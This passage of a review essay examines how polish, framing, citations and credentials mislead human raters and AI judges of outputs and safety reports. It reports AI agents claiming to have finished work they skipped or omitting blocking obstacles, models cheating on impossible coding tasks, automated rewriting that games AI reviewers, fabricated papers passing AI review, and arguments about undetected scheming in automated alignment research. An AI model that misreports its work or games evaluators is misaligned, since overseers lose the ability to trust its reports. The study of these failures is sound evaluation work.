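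*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* also raises a serious objection to the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. By their estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the stories. Training like this could teach a model to sound correct, but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

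When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the version with general chat preferences, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Besides restoring the missing text, they switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. In another run with the new model but the old truncated text, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests the missing text mattered a great deal. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

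The false approvals are therefore good evidence that people under time pressure can miss errors in persuasive or opaque outputs, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces such outputs. The study also asked raters to judge only correctness, not safety, although a hidden bug may make a program unsafe.

### Whether people check at all

Outside experiments, nobody makes users judge an answer before they use it. Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January, for its AI Fluency Index. Claude produced a document, piece of code, interactive tool or similar output in 1,209 of them. Compared with users in the other 8,621 conversations, users in these were less likely to

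- identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points)
- check facts (by 3.7 points)
- question the model's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

Users examined the result less but gave more direction at the start. They clarified their goals more often (by 14.7 points) and specified a format more often (by 14.5 points).

Chance is probably not the explanation. If the conversations are independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference between groups of these sizes is at most about 3.0 points, reached when half of all conversations contain a given behaviour.

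Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also suggests that factual precision may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, or that users may have checked the output outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each behaviour as present or absent, and it may detect checking less reliably in some kinds of conversation than in others. The data are observational, so researchers can't use them to determine which explanations are right. To isolate the effect of polish, an experimenter could randomly give users a rough or a finished-looking version of the same document and record what they do with it, including outside the chat.

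People who don't check may also fail to notice that an assistant is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant and answer again. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, though the researchers don't treat this difference as real.

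Conversation was also much more persuasive than a one-line hint that only named an answer. Like the comparison between long explanations and bare statements, this one doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a conversation also adds arguments. Of the persuasive strategies the assistants used, flattery was the most closely associated with success, but Jones and colleagues did not assign it at random, so it may have been more common when the participant was already wavering. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students who were told not to consult outside sources, so the study measures how well people judge when they can't check, not how often they choose to check.

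### When polish fails to win people over

People don't always prefer the more pleasing assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly, and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions. Some participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and the others got feedback on emails they had written.

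Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one. Participants rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users a good deal, and the final emails were no better or worse.

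The ratings are weak evidence about whether people can recognise accuracy, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the participants never saw the separate test. The accuracy-first version also differed in both content and presentation. Naveed and Fain do establish that the same assistants can rank in opposite orders on satisfaction and accuracy.

Participants in the trust experiments showed no sign of being put off by text that sounds like AI, though some people might be. Jones and colleagues found that participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human ones 65%. The AI advisers may have argued better, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their style. A fair test would give people the same content in a typical chatbot style and in a plainer one, and separately vary whether they are told that an AI wrote it.

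The preference for polish may also change with experience. According to *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency*, people learn how to interpret ease of processing. Its two experiments tested this by changing what ease of processing predicted, for example by making "yes" the correct answer for hard-to-process items. If the theory is right, raters who repeatedly find mistakes in polished replies should begin to trust polish less. A study of people new to chatbots might then overstate the effect of polish on experienced raters, or even get its direction wrong.

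### From accuracy to safety

The most direct evidence on how people judge safety comes from the human checks in two tests of automatic judges. When Eiras and colleagues restyled the replies, people's labels hardly changed, and an opening refusal rarely misled Gao's annotators. People may therefore be fairly hard to mislead about openly harmful content, at least when they read carefully for a small study.

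Openly harmful content is easier to judge than a wrong fact because the evidence is in the reply. A rater can recognise instructions for making a weapon without looking anything up. The experiments on accuracy are more relevant when the danger lies in an error, such as a wrong drug dose or a flaw in security code. A confident tone could then hide the harm, as it hid factual errors from crowdworkers. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the presentation of dangerous errors and asked raters whether the replies were safe.

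### Designing a rating study

A rating study can test this inference with matched pairs. Each rater should see only one version of each reply, and the versions should rotate so that every reply appears equally often in each style. Steyvers and colleagues used this design with their nine styles of explanation. It stops raters from recognising a reply they have already seen in another style, and keeps differences between raters from being mistaken for effects of style. A few raters should also judge some replies again later, in the same style, to measure how much ratings vary when the presentation hasn't changed.

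The raters should resemble the people whose judgement matters. If pharmacists will review a system's medical advice, a test on crowdworkers may exaggerate the effect of presentation. But experienced raters can be misled too, as the students who approved faulty programs knew Python well. An evaluator who can't recruit enough experts can show the same replies to a small group of them and to general raters, then compare how much presentation affects each group.

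A study should give raters the time they will have in practice and, if the budget allows, give some of them much longer. If polish no longer affects judgements when raters have more time, then extending the time limit is a remedy. Shorter sessions may also help. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, but the study's rounds also used different scoring methods, so density may not be the only cause.

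The crowdworkers who could have used Google show that giving raters access to sources isn't enough, so the rating software should record which sources raters open and how long they spend on them. An evaluator can then distinguish raters who checked and were still misled from those who never checked. Ordinary attention checks can't make this distinction. When Hosking and colleagues inserted replies to a different prompt, raters scored them below the genuine reply more than 97% of the time, but raters from the same pool went on to miss most of the factual errors.

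Content and style need separate scores, preferably from separate people. In the same attention check, raters wrongly marked the misplaced replies as less factual, apparently because a reply that was bad in one way seemed bad in others. Oliveira and colleagues also saw evaluators confuse correctness with relevance and consistency. When raters are asked to look for particular errors before giving an overall score, that score depends more on those errors. This can be useful for collecting better labels, but a study of how raters normally behave should get its overall scores from people who haven't seen the list of errors. For safety, the form should also have separate questions about whether a reply is safe and whether it is well written, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's raters used quality to break ties between equally safe replies.

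To measure how often raters catch errors, an evaluator can plant known ones. The evaluator makes the same change to the plain and polished versions of a reply, such as multiplying a dose by ten, and mixes these faulty replies with sound ones. Natural errors are often too rare to use instead. Suppose raters catch 70% of errors in plain replies and 55% in polished ones. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 160 faulty replies in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if the same rater judges many of them. If only 1% of a system's replies are harmful, the evaluator would have to collect about 16,000 replies to find 160 harmful ones. Most of the replies shown to raters should still be sound, because too many planted errors would make raters unusually suspicious.

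The sound replies also reveal why raters miss errors. Here are two invented outcomes for the polished replies:

| | Plain | Polished, outcome A | Polished, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies flagged | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| Sound replies flagged | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.41 | 0.97 |

Sensitivity comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say "yes". It is

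*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

where *H* is the share of faulty replies that raters flag, *F* is the share of sound replies that they flag, and *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. In outcome A, raters distinguish faulty replies from sound ones as well as before, but polish has made them less willing to flag anything. The long explanations had a similar effect, since they raised confidence without changing discrimination. In outcome B, raters have become worse at telling the two apart.

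For outcome A, the evaluator can ask raters to flag a reply whenever they have any doubt, and accept more false alarms. That won't restore the sensitivity lost in outcome B, where raters need more time, better sources or more expertise. Feedback may help in either case, but participants who got it in the trust experiments learned which assistant to believe, which is different from learning to spot a bad argument. An evaluator should therefore give feedback only during training, then measure detection on new replies from several systems, so that raters can't succeed just by remembering which system was unreliable.

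## Judging long reports and research offered as evidence of safety

Research papers, evaluation reports and AI agents' accounts of long tasks are harder to judge than a chatbot's reply. A rater can reread the reply and look up its facts, but the evidence behind a longer document lies in experiments the reader didn't run and logs they may never open, so they have to rely on the author's description of what was done and what it means. Most experiments on this problem use scientific papers, so they measure judgements of scientific merit rather than safety. But readers depend on the author in much the same way when a developer offers a long document as evidence that a system is safe.

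### Reframing a paper without changing its results

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested how much an AI reviewer's score depends on the way a paper frames its results. They gave an automated editor more than 500 recent preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The editor could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, but could not add scientific claims that the original didn't support. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results, but not change the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

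After each revision, an AI reviewer scored the new PDF using the official guidelines of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The editor then used the reviewer's comments to revise again, for up to eight rounds.

| AI reviewer | Score before | Score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
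| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three reviewers, the mean gain was 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Picking the best of several noisy scores produces some gain by luck, but this probably explains little of the increase, because another method that searched through up to 256 versions of the abstract on a subset of papers gained only 0.46 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.27 with Sonnet 4.5. A single rewrite of the whole paper gained 0.33 and 0.25, so an author who asks a chatbot to improve a draft once should expect a much smaller gain than 1.21 points.

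Rounds of revision that reframed the paper improved its reviews more often than rounds that tidied it. The editor kept a revision only if it improved the reviews, which happened in 30.8% of rounds. The rate was 49.3% for rounds that repositioned the paper among earlier work and 44.9% for rounds that expanded the discussion, but 27.8% for rounds that polished the prose and 29.8% for rounds that reformatted tables. A round could include several kinds of edit, and the editor chose them in response to criticism, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one kind.

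Stressing a paper's strengths was also more reliable than answering criticism. Reviewers saw greater strengths after 86.1% of rounds, while their criticisms became milder after 68.4% and harsher after the other 31.6%. Praise could outweigh harsher criticism, since the criticisms had become harsher in 15.8% of the rounds where the score rose.

In one case, a paper that tested five methods on two datasets went from 3 to 6 out of 10 after a revision that added no new evidence. The reviewer had complained that two datasets were too few for a top conference. The revised paper called them "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer repeated the phrase as a strength. Three of the six original criticisms disappeared and the other three became milder. But when a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, its score usually stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5.

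Some of this may not count as presentation. A discussion section explains what follows from the results, and a good explanation of why two datasets are enough is an argument that deserves some weight. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that if a score changes while the science stays the same, the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but the change alone can't show whether the cause was clearer writing or manipulation. Independent experts could settle this by judging which set of reviews was more accurate. The experiment also used only AI reviewers, so human experts might respond differently.

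### Fabricated papers and ignored warnings

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. The papers used five kinds of deception, separately or together, including exaggerated improvements, selective comparisons and invented statistics. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and their average score decided whether it was accepted. The researchers used 200 real ICLR submissions to set the acceptance threshold, aiming to match the conference's rate of about 32%.

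At that threshold, the panel accepted 67% of the papers with exaggerated improvements, about twice the rate for real submissions. It accepted 32% of those with selective comparisons and 44% of those that relied on polish, such as consistent terms and professional layout. Lowering the threshold by a third of a point, which is equivalent to one reviewer giving one more point, raised the highest acceptance rate to 82%.

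These papers don't isolate the effect of presentation, because the invented results would have been impressive if true. The reviewers read each paper once and could not run code or inspect data. A human reviewer with only the PDF would face the same difficulty, and the experiment had no human reviewers for comparison.

As a reviewer, o3 raised concerns about integrity in 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the type of deception. It still gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. For o4-mini, that share was as high as 100%, but it flagged so few papers that each 100% figure appears to be based on only two to five.

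Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication made them raise more concerns, but they also accepted more papers. On a set of 100 papers, half real and half fabricated, the share that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, while the acceptance rate rose from 28% to 44%. If those rates cover the whole set, some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real papers, which would not be a mistake. But the reviewers were poor at telling real papers from fabricated ones. The best of them, o3, labelled 82% of the fabricated papers as suspect but also 45% of the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did not label any paper as suspect.

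Jiang and colleagues recommend against accepting a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. The same rule makes sense for safety reports, because a high average score can't compensate for evidence that may not exist. False alarms are common, so reviewers should respond to a flag by checking the data rather than making an accusation.

### Errors that survive human approval

The automated authors in both experiments were built to win over reviewers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that a safety assessment can be compelling and wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. The authors work at UK AISI. They consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help to show that the next is not scheming, meaning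 that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what these substitutes show takes judgement. There are no clear criteria for a correct answer, and people make systematic errors.
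3. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. Human reviewers tend to share the same blind spots, so they will pass many of the remaining errors.
5. A safety assessment combines many results that may depend on the same assumptions. If its authors treat these results as independent, they will be overconfident even when each result is correct as far as it goes.
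6. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here, a developer might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system.

To illustrate the third premise with invented numbers, suppose an agent's early reports contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. Training then removes nine-tenths of the errors that reviewers can catch and none of those they can't, leaving 8 that they catch and 20 that they miss. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers catch also falls, from 80% to 29%. Reviewers may trust the reports far more because they find a tenth as many errors, even though just as many get past them as before.

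Shared assumptions can have an even larger effect. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that a model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and the reader still gives a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative. The probability of scheming is then

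0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

which is about 100 times higher.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, and point out that most 19th-century physicists believed in an ether that carried light. They expect AI agents' errors to be harder to catch because training selects for work that wins approval, and because agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents with the same weights may also make the same mistakes, and agents may produce more work than people can review and eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

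Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how many errors would go undetected. Their examples of current failures are tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught all of these, so they don't show that people miss such errors. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which raters approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained, is more relevant, despite the flaws in that training.

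The sixth premise is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a model gives careless medical advice, its developer can find out from limited use and correct the assessment. Limited use reveals much less about behaviour that appears only when a model has a chance to do serious damage.

Agents might instead learn good judgement from tasks that people can check, then apply it to tasks that people can't. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody could confirm this without already being able to judge the harder tasks. People could also break a difficult judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim until a person needs to judge only one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this could help, but say that some steps would still need difficult judgements and that existing methods don't properly combine results that share assumptions.

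Parts of the argument can be tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Evaluators could also give agents research questions whose answers were published after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known results.

### Reports of unfinished work

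People who use AI agents for long tasks already encounter misleading reports. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early on large, difficult projects and claimed to have finished. Their reports listed everything they had done, sometimes with check marks, but omitted or played down the parts they had skipped, which tended to be the harder ones.

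Having a second AI review the work helped, but the reports sometimes misled it too, occasionally even when the reviewer's instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Some runs that cheated looked better to the reviewer than runs that had achieved more. Greenblatt estimated that prompts and reviews tailored to the problem fixed about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another. When Greenblatt asked the model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't.

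These are one researcher's impressions, from tasks that were harder and less closely supervised than most. In a comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted that the problem was more common than they had thought. But they argued that current models don't plan to deceive and generally admit mistakes when asked, so this failure is easier to detect than scheming would be. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but found it only slightly reassuring, because he already considered scheming unlikely in models at this level.

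Another commenter compared the models to employees who exaggerate their achievements to win promotion, and suggested that AI might be easier to correct than a human organisation. Someone replied that employees who lie risk being fired, but models don't. A third person doubted that this risk makes people honest, since they may only learn not to get caught. One commenter also warned that a model could try its best and still produce a convincing but wrong solution. To a reader of the report, the model's motive matters less than whether the work supports the claims.

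Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where experts disagree about what counts as good work. Seven months later, results for another company's models were mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers also complained of tasks ending too soon. OpenAI believes some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

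Failing to mention a missing file changes the substance of a report as well as its presentation. A reader who has learned to ignore confident prose will still miss the omission, because nothing in the text reveals it. To find it, they have to compare the report with the original instructions and the log of the agent's actions.

### Whether good writing still indicates good work

Reviewers used to have some reason to treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined whether this is still true. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 and detected AI assistance from the wording of the abstracts. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they compared the complexity of the writing with whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or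 conference by the end of the period.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no detected AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal, as did a separate analysis of promotional language.

Complexity here means longer sentences and words with more syllables, which is not the same as good writing. The results don't show that AI assistance caused the reversal. The detector probably missed papers whose authors heavily edited the AI's text, so careless authors may be overrepresented in the AI-assisted group. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, and the papers predate today's models.

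Still, these findings give readers little reason to trust a safety report because it is well written. Polish isn't a reason for distrust either, since a careful researcher may use AI to write in a second language. After adopting AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the preprint archive, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will give more weight to authors' status and institutions.

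### How to read a report that argues for safety

A reader can reduce the influence of framing by examining the evidence before the author's interpretation of it:

1. List the claims that the conclusion depends on. If an agent wrote the report, list everything its instructions required as well.
2. Write down what evidence each claim needs, before looking at what the report offers.
3. Find that evidence in the tables, data, code or logs, and mark any claim that has none.
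4. Rerun the important results, or check a random sample of the underlying items.
5. Note which claims would fail together if one assumption were wrong.
6. Give a verdict on each claim, and withhold approval while any serious doubt about the evidence is unresolved.
7. Read the discussion last, and change a verdict only if it points to evidence or a valid argument that the earlier steps missed.

Suppose an agent reports that a medical chatbot is ready for release because it answered 980 of 1,000 test questions safely. The reader might record:

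| Claim | Evidence in the report | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran all 1,000 questions | One sentence in the summary | Count the replies in the log |
| 980 replies were safe | A table of labels and the saved replies | Have a pharmacist relabel a random sample |
| The questions resemble those patients ask | One sentence in the introduction | Compare them with real questions |

The size of the sample depends on how rare an error the reader needs to find. If a fraction *p* of the replies labelled safe are actually unsafe, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is about

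1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A reader who checks 59 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 5% of the labels are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the reader needs to check about 300 replies to have the same chance. The reader must choose the sample, because an author could select the replies that look best.

The comparison with real questions may matter most, because relabelling every reply correctly would not help if the test left out children's doses. A persuasive discussion could make that gap sound like a deliberate choice of scope. A reader who recorded the gap before reading the discussion can ask whether the explanation is good enough. None of these experiments tested this order of reading, but an evaluator could by giving half the reviewers the full report at once and the other half the evidence first.

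## Weighing citations, credentials and certificates

Few readers can check every claim in a safety report, so most also consider who supports it. The report may cite published papers, carry the name of a large accounting firm or come with a certificate. These institutional signals can save readers a lot of work, because someone else may already have checked the claims. But an author can also add them without improving the rest of the report.

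### When a signal is evidence

A signal is evidence of safety only if safe systems have it more often than unsafe ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × P(signal | safe) / P(signal | unsafe)

Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 60% of safe systems have a badge and 50% of unsafe ones do too, seeing the badge multiplies the odds by 1.2. The probability that the system is safe rises only from 50% to about 55%. A missing badge lowers it from 50% to about 44%. A developer can truthfully say that most safe systems have the badge, but the reader also needs to know what share of unsafe ones do.

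A useful signal is hard to fake, and harder for unsafe systems to obtain than for safe ones. A test that unsafe systems usually fail helps to tell the two apart, but a fee that every applicant pays doesn't. If an audit passes 60% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones, a certificate raises the probability of safety from 50% to 92%. If half of the unsafe systems that fail the audit come with a forged certificate, 52.5% of unsafe systems appear certified, and a certificate raises the probability only to 53%.

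A useful signal can also be checked. A reader who can look up each certificate and discard the forgeries is back at 92%. *The ISO-Burg* (Ramaley, 2024) reports that the International Accreditation Forum's public database detects an estimated 20,000 fake certificates a year. The forum, which published the article, is made up of organisations that approve the bodies that issue certificates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two health ministries in the Middle East submitted all their certificates for medical device quality systems to be checked, and only half proved credible. Some of the others may have been genuine but missing from the database, which even in 2024 held only about half of the 2.4 million valid certificates.

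Finally, a citation, credential or certificate must be relevant to the claim it is used to support. A genuine certificate for energy management is no evidence that a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

Five independent badges like the first would raise the probability from 50% to 71%. But five badges earned with the same questionnaire might provide no more evidence than one, as with research papers that share an assumption.

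### How models respond to citations

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests whether a citation changes how a language model treats a claim. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in all four combinations, and also presents each claim without a citation. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine.

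The main measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of replies, excluding refusals, that a second model, Qwen3-8B, marks as hallucinations. Qwen3-8B reads each reply along with the correct label for the claim and details of the source. A high rate should mean that the tested model often denied the claim if it was true, or accepted it if it was false, so the rate covers more than invented facts. But the yes-or-no mark doesn't record the reason, so a reply that accepted a true claim might also count as a hallucination if it vouched for the invented source.

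Adding a citation of either kind raised the rate, averaged over true and false claims, in all seven models. The table shows the change in percentage points for fabricated citations.

| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | −13.9 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fell, by 6.5 to 13.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | Rose, by at most 4.6 |
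| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | Rose, by at most 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | Rose, by at most 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | No clear change |

With citations, the first three models made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as they would if a citation made them more inclined to reject any claim. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under authority pressure. That description fits these models poorly, because a model that deferred to citations would accept true claims more often. The researchers also suggest that citations prompt closer scrutiny in some model families. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini did worse on both kinds of claim, which a general shift towards rejection can't explain.

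Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. But "real" means only that the publication exists. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the general knowledge claims had details borrowed from papers on other subjects. A model might reasonably doubt a claim about a film if its only source is a medical journal. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about irrelevant and invented citations than about accurate ones.

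The prestige of the cited journal hardly mattered. Across four tiers of prestige, the rate varied by at most 3.7 points, with no consistent order. The wording of the citation mattered more, changing the rate by 4 to 17 points depending on the model. Opening with "According to" and the source was usually among the riskiest formats, and giving only an author and year was the safest in six models.

Prestige can matter more when a model has to choose between sources. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers. They kept each title and abstract the same but swapped details such as the venue, citation counts and authors' records between high- and low-prestige papers. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, but only 41% of those changes moved to the paper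 with the higher authority score. Some of the changes are probably noise, since the models ran at their default settings. When the researchers inflated the credentials of mid-ranking papers, 21.7% of recommendations changed, and 68% of those changes favoured higher authority.

Venue was the strongest of five signals in a pilot with three small models. This doesn't necessarily contradict AuthorityBench, where the models saw one citation at a time and had nothing to compare it with.

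A judge's explanation is also a poor guide to whether prestige influenced its recommendation. When Jinadu and colleagues firmly told the models to consider only the abstracts, the share of explanations that mentioned authority fell from 32% to 8%, but the share of recommendations that changed after a swap fell only from 44% to 31%. A milder instruction made the three most capable models, taken together, slightly more sensitive to the swap.

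### How models respond to expert endorsements

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave eleven open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with one line stating, without reasons, that a certain kind of person thinks the answer is, say, B. They varied the person's expertise and whether the endorsed answer was right.

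Both kinds of endorsement generally had more influence when they came from someone more senior. The clearest case is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. These are the changes in its accuracy, in percentage points:

| Endorser | Endorsement is right | Endorsement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
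| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident in its answers. Even so, giving more weight to a physician than to a first-year student is not in itself a mistake. If the physician is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the questions, the expected change in accuracy is

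38.1*q* − 35.6(1 − *q*)

This is positive whenever *q* is above about 48%. A real physician would probably do better than that on medical exam questions, so deferring to one would help this model. But anyone can type "board-certified physician", and the model has no way to check whether it's true.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as easy to sway as others, but their method doesn't give reasoning a fair test. They read each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting the model write out its reasoning first. One reasoning model got only 23% of the algebra questions right without an endorsement, which is close to guessing. They also tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters.

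The researchers found a link between an expert's title and an expert's way of writing. They recorded a model's internal activations on correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without titles, and calculated the average difference. Subtracting this difference from the model's activations as it answered questions made it less likely to accept a wrong answer endorsed by a physician. The model may therefore represent sounding like an expert and being called one in similar ways. If so, removing credentials from a document may leave some of its apparent authority.

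### Why fake authority sometimes backfires

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, safety judges ignored a fake source or marked the reply down for it. Differences between the experiments could explain why a physician's endorsement had so much more influence.

How much an endorsement sways a model may depend partly on how much the model can assess for itself. Tweets that promote a conspiracy theory are misinformation whatever source they name, so a safety judge doesn't need the source to reach a verdict. A model that can't solve an algebra problem has little except the endorsement to go on. Consistent with this, the models in *Who Endorsed It?* changed their answers most on the algebra questions, where their unaided accuracy was also lowest. The paper suggests another reason, that training may have made the models more cautious about medicine.

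Plausibility may matter too. The safety judges saw a vague source under a list of tweets, which looks suspicious, while a job title gives no reason for suspicion. The models also differed, and no experiment varied these factors separately.

An evaluator can't predict from these results whether a credential will make a particular judge more lenient or stricter, so they would have to test that judge with matched pairs. It is often simpler to remove credentials before the judge reads the text and have a person or a search tool verify them separately.

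### A seal that pointed the wrong way

People face the same problem when they buy things online. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a well-known certifier, with websites that did not. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up with disposable email addresses and installed downloads to look for spam and spyware.

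| | TRUSTe seal | No seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |

Among sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.45. By Bayes' rule, a user who was 50% confident that a site was trustworthy should have dropped to 31% on seeing the seal.

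Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, where the sites that gain most from looking trustworthy are the keenest to get a seal. This can happen only if the certifier admits them. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints required a change at any member site.

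The seal was still associated with untrustworthy sites when Edelman considered only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be correct, because SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify, so users could not rely on the seal as a promise of general good conduct.

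The reputation of a certifier's first members can keep users trusting such a seal, and sites paying for it, for years. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of those it listed in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

The BBBOnLine programme, which evaluated applicants in more detail, may have done better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though its better result could be due to chance. Its checks were slow, and the programme later closed to new applicants.

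### A firm's name on unchecked text

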